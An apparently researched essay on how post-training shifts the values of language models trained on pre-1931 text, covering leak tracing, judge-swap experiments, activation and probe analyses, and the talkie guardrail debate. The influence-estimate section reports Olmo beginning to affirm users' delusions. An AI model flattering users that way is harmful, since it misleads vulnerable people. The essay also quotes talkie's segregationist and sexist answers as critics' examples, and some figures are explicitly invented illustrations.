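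*Timeo Danaos* reports that Socratic questioning led talkie to abandon its modern-sounding judgement of the Catholic Church and liberal democracy, and treats that judgement as a bias from preference tuning. If tuned talkie does yield more easily to its questioner, this part of the argument is weaker, because the model might abandon any judgement, whatever its source. Both of the preprint's tests used the tuned version, so a simple next step would be to have the base version continue neutral passages on the same subject.

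In their preprint, Yakura and colleagues also report that a moderation program, Qwen3Guard, flagged the corrected view but not the original. A filter like this affects which answers users see, but not the model itself. The team therefore asks researchers to report which parts of a system generate text and which only filter it. Researchers can study the model alone by downloading talkie and running it without the filter.

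### Searching the corpus for the view and its reasons

To distinguish leakage from dissenting views of the period, a researcher can search the pretraining corpus for both the judgement and the reason the model gave. Suppose the model says the married woman's job is proper because living on a husband's wages makes a wife his dependant. Passages by Gilman and her allies would match both the judgement and the reason. If the model instead says that work helps a woman to grow as a person, and the corpus contains many defences of women's work but almost none on that ground, the reason may have come from post-training even if the judgement came from the corpus. A match on both doesn't prove that the judgement came from the corpus, because a model can attach a reason found there to a judgement it learned elsewhere.

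The researcher also has to check the date inside each matching volume, because a volume may be dated by the first year of its series. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to volumes that passed the date filter for this reason. TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic on November 27, 1918. The researchers found a passage about the new republic in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced that answer to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

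Luo and colleagues rightly call these passages only potential sources. The passage in *Mineral Resources* dates the declaration to October 18, so the model either learned its November date elsewhere or made it up. The passage does show that the corpus contained text from after 1913.

The answer about the Civil Rights Act contained a judgement as well as a fact, since it said the Act had "expanded freedom of choice" by removing barriers. The passage from the House journal credits Martin Luther King and his movement with bringing about the legislation, so the approval may have leaked along with the fact. But the researchers could find the passage only because the answer named a datable law. A search for praise of freedom of choice would have returned a huge number of pre-1913 passages.

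The source of a third leak is still unknown. The version of TypewriterLM tuned on the large instruction set dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919. The answers in that set came from documents the researchers believed were old, so a misdated volume might have entered the tuning data as well as the pretraining data. Later text could then reach a model during post-training even if no modern model wrote it.

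A search should also record the decade of each match. Later texts probably dominate talkie's corpus, as Underwood and colleagues point out, so an opinion that sounds modern to a reader of Victorian novels may have been ordinary in the 1920s.

Outsiders can search TypewriterLM's corpus because its makers have released their datasets. In May 2026, talkie-lm's public page listed three models but no datasets, so nobody outside the team could check whether talkie's training data included nineteenth-century liberal Catholic writers. Searching public collections of digitised books would be a rough substitute.

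Researchers could test whether a suspect document changed the model's opinion by training small models with and without it, since finding the document does not show that it had this effect. The developer of *Lüshi-1840* used this kind of design to test a cutoff, and each 294-million-parameter model took about four hours to train on one H100 processor. The same method could compare models trained with and without the misdated serials. Models this small might not give coherent opinions, but researchers could still compare the log-odds of approving and disapproving endings.

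### Testing the model after each stage

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at a particular point in training. Testing a checkpoint from the end of each stage shows when a judgement became common. For talkie, the useful checkpoints would be the base model and the versions saved after each later stage: the old reference works, the preference tuning with Claude Sonnet, and the conversations with Claude Opus. talkie-lm has published only the base and final versions, so outsiders can measure the total change but not how much each stage contributed. TypewriterLM is easier to study this way because its base model and both instruction-tuned versions are public and it had no preference tuning.

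Stage tests can also show whether a model is drawing more conclusions from period principles, since tuning may make it better at following arguments of every kind. A researcher could give each version a premise and ask what follows for the married woman. The model should conclude that she may take the job if the premise is that adults should choose their own occupations, and that she should refuse it if the premise is that a wife's first duty is to her household. If tuning makes both conclusions more frequent, the model has become better at reasoning, but if only approval becomes more frequent, the tuning has favoured one side.

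### Changing only the judge

When approval rises during preference tuning, the judge's preferences, the requests and the extra training could each have contributed. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers can repeat the stage from the same checkpoint with a different judge.

In an invented comparison, a base model approves of the married woman's job in 23 per cent of its verdicts. Instruction tuning on grounded examples, whose answers come from old text, raises this to 28 per cent. The researchers then make two copies of this model. Preference tuning with a modern judge raises approval to 60 per cent in one copy, while the same tuning with a historical judge raises it to 35 per cent in the other.

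| Comparison | Change in approval (percentage points) | Odds of approval multiplied by | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to grounded version | +5 | 1.3 | The instruction tuning |
| Grounded version to historical judge | +7 | 1.4 | The whole preference stage, with a historical judge |
| Grounded version to modern judge | +32 | 3.9 | The whole preference stage, with a modern judge |
| Historical judge to modern judge | +25 | 2.8 | The judge alone |

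The last row shows the effect of replacing one judge with the other, provided that both runs used the same requests, number of updates and β (the setting that limits how far the model moves). Approval also rose by 12 points with the historical judge, so the modern judge does not account for the full 37-point rise from the base model.

The 25-point difference still depends on what the historical judge prefers. If it marks down answers in favour of married women's work, the difference reflects both the historical judge lowering approval and the modern judge raising it. A run in which a program picks the preferred answer at random would provide a neutral comparison, because the model would go through just as many updates but the choices would have no consistent direction. If approval ended at 31 per cent in that run, the modern judge would have raised it 29 points above neutral and the historical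 judge 4.

Even with the random run, the researchers would not know which of the modern judge's preferences mattered. The judge might favour women's employment, or a milder tone that happened to accompany approval. All the runs share the same requests, so the 25 points would not reveal a slant in the requests. The 5-point rise from instruction tuning could come from the modern models that selected the grounded examples, or from the base model learning to give a verdict at all. Leaked text could also account for part of the original 23 per cent.

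Training results also vary by chance, so one run per judge is not enough. If the researchers trained three copies with each judge and the results within each set of three had a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 25-point difference would run from about 11 to 39 points.

No one appears to have published a judge swap on a historical model. TypewriterLM would be a good model to try it on, because the preference tuning could start from its grounded versions.

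### The same post-training on talkie's modern twin

Researchers can make the opposite comparison with Talkie's modern twin, keeping the post-training the same and changing the pretraining. talkie-lm released the twin for controlled comparisons of this kind.

Suppose the twin's base model approves of the married woman's job in 88 per cent of verdicts, and post-training has raised talkie's approval from 23 to 60 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 5. If post-training works mainly through a judge that reweights existing views, it should also multiply the twin's odds by about 5, raising its approval from 88 to about 97 per cent. If post-training instead teaches both models to copy a stance from example answers, they should end up with similar approval rates regardless of where they started, and the twin's approval might fall. Comparing the two models would therefore help to show how post-training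 changed talkie, as well as by how much.

Other developers have begun to tune the twin. The model card for *talkie-web-13b-it-dpo (partial checkpoint)* describes a version that had instruction tuning and then 1,500 of a planned 4,000 steps of online direct preference optimization. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, as it was for talkie. The run used a low β of 0.05 and gradually updated the reference copy to follow the model instead of keeping it frozen, so the penalty did little to hold the model near its starting point. Even if someone finished the run, the result would be an imperfect match for talkie unless the instruction data and settings were also the same.

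Another developer has tuned both base models with the same recipe, but only for coding. As coding agents, the tuned talkie solved 4.48 per cent of test tasks, according to ricdomolm's *talkie web coder*, and the tuned twin solved 5.75 per cent, according to ricdomolm's *talkie 1930 coder*. Given the stated uncertainties of 0.69 and 1.04 points, it is unclear which is better. The experiment shows that people outside talkie's team can give both models the same tuning, but nobody seems to have compared the two models' values afterwards.

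The twin is an imperfect control because it differs from talkie in more than the date of its text. Talkie learned from machine transcriptions of old print, which contain many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on such transcriptions gets only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, or about 70 per cent after simple cleaning. Talkie also does worse than the twin on standard tests, even after questions anachronistic for 1930 are removed. A weaker model might respond differently to the same tuning for reasons unrelated to its opinions.

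Online preference tuning adds another difference between the two runs, because the judge chooses among different opinions in each. Researchers could use a fixed set of answer pairs for both, but answers typical of one model may be very unlikely from the other.

### Comparing activations before and after tuning

Tests of a model's answers can miss changes that the test questions don't bring out. Researchers can look for these changes by running the same text through the base and tuned versions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The resulting numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as refusals or legal language. *SAE on activation differences*, a two-week project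 on a modern model, found such features valuable for understanding what tuning had changed. In other work on modern models, narrow fine-tuning changed activations so consistently that researchers could infer the subject of the tuning from the differences on the first few tokens of unrelated web text.

bigsnarfdude has tried a simpler comparison on talkie. The blogger measured the distance between a version's average activations for text with and without a Victorian appeal to authority. The largest distance in any layer was 139.5 for the tuned version and 10.2 for the base version, a ratio of nearly 14, although under the most forceful appeal the tuned version had changed its answers only about twice as often. bigsnarfdude concludes that preference tuning installed more than the answers reveal.

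That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The blogger reports raw distances, and activations tend to be larger in later layers. The tuned version's peak was in the last of 40 layers, while the base version's was in the middle, so some of the ratio may reflect larger activations overall. A more general contrast involving authority shrank after tuning, from 2.8 to 1.5. The two versions also differ by all of talkie's post-training, not just preference tuning.

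*SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a second post by the same blogger five days later, pointed to a different stage of training. The blogger compared talkie's parameters at three checkpoints, including one between instruction tuning and preference tuning. For each of several layers, the blogger found the main direction in which training had changed the parameters, then measured its alignment with a direction associated with appeals to authority, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For instruction tuning, the alignment was 0.94 in an early layer and close to zero in the others. Preference tuning changed the parameters far more, but the alignment was below 0.17 in every layer measured. Taken at face value, these results mean that instruction tuning taught talkie to respond to authority.

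The middle checkpoint is not among talkie-lm's public releases, and bigsnarfdude does not say where it came from. If someone made it by tuning the base model independently, subtracting it from the official final version would compare two separate training runs instead of two stages of one run. The posts are also informal, and they examine deference to authority, not moral opinions such as views on women's work. Still, they appear to be the only published attempts to compare a historical model's internals before and after tuning.

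*TimeCapsule* (2026), a paper on the model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, compares the internals of models trained on text from different eras, not of one model at different training stages. It reports that the association between "time" and "factory" is 2.1 times stronger in the Victorian model than in a modern one. Comparing a base model with its tuned version in the same way could show whether tuning had moved "wife" closer to "wages", though closeness alone would not show approval.

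### Probes for moral concepts

A probe checks whether a model's activations contain a particular concept. For example, Yu and colleagues found moral directions in modern models. Nobody appears to have tried moral probes on a historical model.

As a control, they compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, such as odd but harmless behaviour, so that a probe would not just detect disapproval. This would be especially useful for talkie, because its instruction data came partly from etiquette manuals, which may have made it more sensitive to bad manners without changing its moral judgements. Historians would need to check that a reader of 1910 would sort the scenarios into the same two categories, because people then treated some matters as moral that many now treat as conventional.

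Researchers could build a probe on the base model and apply it to each later checkpoint. If the question about the married woman's job at first activated the direction for authority and later the one for fairness, tuning would have changed which moral concern the model connects with it. The probe could not show whether the new connection came from Gilman or from Claude.

### Tracing an answer to its training examples

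Influence estimates address that question more directly, by scoring each training example for its effect on a given answer. The classic formula is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example).

Here g is the gradient of a text's log-probability, the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current parameters. A positive score means that giving the example slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

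A related method predicts the effect of a whole dataset. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, used only the preference data to predict changes in Olmo 3's values. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean they were in the same order.

Scores for single examples are harder to interpret. When researchers traced why Olmo had begun to affirm users' delusions, the highest-scoring comparison favoured compliance over refusal, as they expected. The lowest-scoring one favoured refusal, and the researchers could not tell from the scores why examples like it had failed to prevent the change. Removing the highest-scoring examples and training again gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the behaviour weakens.

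No published study seems to have applied influence estimates to a historical model. TypewriterLM is the most practical candidate, since its pretraining and instruction data are both available. High scores for reformers' books would point to period dissent, and high scores for misdated serials would point to leakage. But many passages may support the same opinion, and then each gets a small score because removing it alone changes almost nothing.

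### When a period minority and a modern judge both contribute

The hardest case is a view that the model learned from a minority of period writers and that post-training made more frequent but did not otherwise change. The base model already expresses the view, the corpus contains it with authentic reasons, and the model states it without using later facts or words.

How often the final model expresses the view also depends on both causes together. In the invented comparison, suppose that without Gilman and similar writers in the corpus, the grounded version would have approved of the married woman's job in 2 per cent of verdicts instead of 28. If the modern judge still multiplied the odds of approval by 3.9, approval would have risen only to about 7 per cent.

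| Corpus | Approval before preference tuning (%) | Approval after tuning with the modern judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With the reformers | 28 | 60 |
| Without the reformers | 2 | 7 |

Removing only the reformers lowers the final 60 per cent approval by 53 points, and removing only the judge lowers it by 32. These drops total 85 points, which is more than the original 60, so the approval can't be divided into a historical part and a modern part that add up to the whole.

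Leakage can complicate this case further. Modern editors are more likely to reprint dissenters whom later readers admire and to write introductions to their books, so a corpus that contains Gilman's book may also contain a misdated edition with a 1970s introduction praising it. A search would have to separate that introduction from Gilman's own text.

Researchers can still estimate how much tuning increased approval of the view, but they need a reliable figure for the base model. If the base model's approval ranges from 15 to 40 per cent depending on the set of prompts, 60 per cent approval after tuning could mean that tuning multiplied the odds of approval by anywhere from 2.3 to 8.5.

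## Should post-training leave the period's values alone?

Even when developers know how far post-training moved their model's values, they still have to decide whether to reverse the change, accept it or push further. The sharpest public disagreement about this is over talkie, whose makers tried to keep present-day judgements out of the model, while critics wanted them to do more about the judgements it had absorbed from its historical training text.

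### The objection to talkie

In July 2026, Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science at Canadian universities, published *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a critique of the public chatbot. They describe asking talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie refused, saying that the association would harm the child and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. The critique also quotes a statement that women are intellectually inferior to men.

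Polay and colleagues accept that people printed such opinions before 1931. They object that the website advertises "an LM from 1930", which could lead a casual user to take the answers for what people in 1930 believed. The corpus probably comes mostly from white, male and well-off writers. Historians have worked for decades to recover what such a record leaves out, for example by using colonial ledgers to trace the lives of enslaved people, and the three critics think talkie undermines that work.

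The answer about the professor illustrates their point well. A Black parent in Washington in 1930 might have had a son or daughter at Howard University, where many of the professors were Black. Talkie gave a white segregationist's answer without labeling it as such. The critics' argument is weaker when they attribute the remark about women largely to the white elite, because people outside that elite left little in print on the subject and may have agreed.

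Single answers can't show how often talkie expresses these views. But the answer about the professor is some evidence about value contamination, because it came from the conversational version, which was preference-tuned with a Claude model as judge. That tuning may have made segregationist answers rarer, but it did not eliminate them.

Farr says she met two of talkie's makers, Nick Levine and Alec Radford, five months before the release and asked what the corpus would include and how they would acknowledge its gaps. By her account, they showed only vague interest and considered the matter outside their present scope. The critics now want the team to release the training data and to design future models with archivists and historians.

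### The developers' answer

Polay and colleagues report that the team described guardrails, the usual post-training that teaches a chatbot to avoid or decline offensive material, as putting "their thumb on the scale". The announcement by Levine and colleagues reflects the same attitude. They tried to post-train talkie free from modern influence, and they warn that it reflects the values of its texts and can therefore offend people. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that the makers similarly chose not to sanitise the pretraining text because doing so would distort the historical record.

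The critics reply that the makers had already biased the model when they chose its sources, and they are right that the corpus is not neutral. Göttlich and colleagues report a similar warning from Ahmad, a participant in a workshop they organised in Zurich, who argued that models built on unevenly preserved archives risk reproducing colonial hierarchies.

Guardrails would not correct that bias, however. If talkie learned to decline the question about the professor, users would no longer see the segregationist's answer but would still learn nothing about what Howard's professors or their students' parents thought. Refusal training would also add a second bias that is harder to describe, because a developer can list the books in a corpus but not every opinion that the training has altered.

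More varied sources would address the complaint more directly. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages, partly to widen the range of perspectives. In Res Obscura, Breen proposes a cheaper option: post-training the same base model on different kinds of old text. A version tuned on the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, would learn to converse from accused criminals and witnesses instead of etiquette manuals. This would change the model's voice, and probably its opinions, without applying present-day preferences about the answers. Neither plan would produce the complete record that Polay and colleagues ask for. They say the handwritten and multilingual sources for it do not exist in machine-readable form.

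### Changing the model, hiding its answers or explaining them

Both sides use "guardrails" loosely to cover three different measures: training the model to hold different values, filtering what it writes, and telling users what its sources leave out. Considering each measure separately makes the dispute easier to assess.

Only training changes the model itself. If developers reward talkie for rejecting segregation, its answers become more likely to express a present-day preference. This is value contamination, even though the developers do it deliberately and for good reasons. The training may also weaken answers they didn't mean to change. Dierking and colleagues found that such training can make modern models worse at arguing the other side on request, so a historian who asked this version of talkie for the segregationist case of 1910 might get a feeble answer.

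Talkie's makers added a filter, Qwen3Guard, to the website after the release. When it flags the user's message or talkie's reply, the website hides the reply behind a notice that the message is potentially inappropriate, with a button marked "Show it anyway". The filter does not affect researchers who download the model.

A filter can still distort a study that collects answers through the website. Suppose talkie gives 100 answers about married women's work, 40 approving and 60 disapproving, and the filter hides only half of the disapproving ones. A researcher who never presses the button sees 40 approving answers and 30 disapproving ones, so approval appears to be 57 per cent instead of 40. Qwen3Guard may well be uneven in this way, because in the exchange about the Catholic Church it flagged talkie's corrected view but not its modern-sounding one. Pressing the button recovers the missing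 answers. But if developers used the filter's decisions to choose training conversations, the filter would act as a judge and change the model's values.

An explanation for users changes neither the model nor which answers they see. Polay and colleagues think the present warning gives the wrong reason for caution, because it calls an answer inappropriate when it should say that the answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past. An experiment by Yakura and colleagues supports their worry that users will generalise, because participants who worked with talkie came away with a lower opinion of the morals of people a century ago. Nobody seems to have tested whether a better notice would make users more careful, though a similar experiment could show one to half of the participants.

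The explanation has to stay outside the model's replies, because training talkie to end each harsh judgement with "though many would disagree" would teach it to hedge.

A fourth measure, removing offensive text from the corpus, would harm research more than any of these. It falls outside the definition of value contamination because it happens before post-training, but it would alter the base model, leaving researchers with no unaltered version to compare with the tuned one.

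### Does conversation require some loss of purity?

Underwood and colleagues give a philosophical reason to doubt that anyone can build an entirely uncontaminated conversational model. They draw on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people understand the past through a "fusion of horizons", in which they bring its world together with their own and reflect on the differences, rather than by reconstructing it untouched by the present. Underwood and colleagues infer that to talk with present-day people, historical models "will have to lose some of their purity".

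The argument is convincing when applied to the form of a conversation. Talkie has to treat a question typed in 2026 as a question, reply to it directly and keep track of what the user said two turns earlier. Developers have no period example of this to follow, so they must supply some of the conventions themselves.

It is less convincing about moral judgements. A model could learn to answer directly and still answer that a wife should not take a paid job. Gadamer's own account in *Truth and Method* gives a reason to preserve such answers. He argues that an interpreter should bring out the tension between an old text and the present instead of smoothing it over, because readers notice their own assumptions when a text conflicts with them. The answers of a talkie that had adopted the values of 2026 would rarely conflict with its users' assumptions, so users would be less likely to notice them.

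Form and judgement overlap, however. If a woman asks talkie about a contract, it might answer her as it would a man, or it might advise her to consult her husband. Treating every user alike is a basic expectation of a modern assistant, but here it is also a position on the standing of women. Developers have to choose between the two responses.

Experiments on modern models suggest that how much post-training changes a model's values depends on who writes the examples. In *Value Drifts*, only one of two general instruction sets made a small Llama model much more neutral about immigration, so a model can learn to follow instructions without that shift. Post-training may affect style even less. Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to tell authentic period prose from text written by language models, and talkie's authenticity score barely changed, from 32.6 out of 100 before post-training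 to 32.1 afterwards, though both scores are poor.

### Which uses actually conflict?

Researchers who want period probabilities and people who want a tolerable conversation partner often need different versions of a model. Talkie's public presentation obscures this difference. As Polay and colleagues complain, its makers describe it both as an experiment in forecasting and as something like a person from 1930.

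| Use | What the user needs | Acceptable changes |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how likely an opinion was in period writing | The base model's probabilities | None, since the base model is enough |
| Classroom conversation | Fluent replies, a named point of view and an account of what the sources omit | Training in conversation, plus a filter if the teacher wants one |
| Asking how readers of the time understood a law | Period meanings, including those of moral words | Training in conversation that leaves those meanings alone |
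| Simulated opinion survey | Direct answers with the same mix of views as the sources | Training in how to answer, with checks that the mix has not changed |

The first two uses do not conflict, because a researcher can work with the base model while a school uses a filtered chatbot. Even in a classroom, though, training the chatbot to hold kinder opinions might lead pupils to conclude that segregation had few defenders. It would be more accurate to tell them who is speaking. Underwood and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can use a description of the speaker. When they gave GPT-5.4 the right questions but shuffled the descriptions of who was answering, its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Talkie is much weaker at these tasks, so naming a Black schoolteacher or a mill owner in the prompt might have less effect on its answers.

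David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, told The Register that a model like it could help people examine how readers of the time might have interpreted laws or events, according to Malwarebytes' *Researchers built a chatbot that only knows the world before 1931* (2026). A lawyer might ask, for example, whether the first readers of an 1890 statute against "cruel" punishment would have thought it covered flogging. If post-training has made talkie more likely to condemn flogging, it may call flogging cruel when those readers would not have. The lawyer would then mistake a judgement of the 2020s for evidence of what the statute meant in 1890.

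Getting direct answers therefore conflicts with preserving period values when a study needs both from the same model, as studies with legal questions or simulated surveys often do. Even then, developers can limit the loss by applying the penalty that Dierking and colleagues propose, with the base model's mix of views as the target. Researchers could then measure any remaining shift and report it with their results.

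### How the projects release their models

Levine and colleagues released both versions of talkie under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, alter and redistribute them. A museum that wanted a gentler talkie could therefore train its own without affecting anyone else's copy. If the makers had published only a version with guardrails trained in, researchers would have had no reliable way to recover the original. But the base version takes up 53.1 gigabytes and needs expensive hardware to run well, so many historians will know only the filtered chatbot.

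The training text is harder to obtain. Duvenaud told the podcast *Hard Fork* that the team wanted to release everything publicly, but Polay and colleagues noted in July that it had not released its data sources. Harvard Magazine reports that much of the text comes from a Harvard collection of nearly a million volumes, released publicly in 2025, but this doesn't identify which volumes were used to train talkie. Random Chaos' *Talkie*, a brief second-hand summary, reports that the team intends to publish the corpus or scripts for rebuilding it. Access to the training text is the critics' most useful demand, because historians could use it to describe the gaps in the record and researchers could check whether a modern-sounding judgement had a period source.

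Ranke-4B's developers restrict access to researchers instead of softening the model's answers. This protects the public from offensive answers without changing the model's values, but it also lets fewer outsiders check whether the tuning preserved the period's judgements as well as the developers hope.

TypewriterLM's developers have published their models and datasets, and they promise safety warnings and guardrails in future releases. The warnings need not affect research, and the guardrails will affect it only if the developers train them into the model and withdraw the earlier versions. If the earlier versions stay available and the new one differs only in its guardrails, researchers could compare the two to measure how guardrails change a historical model's values.
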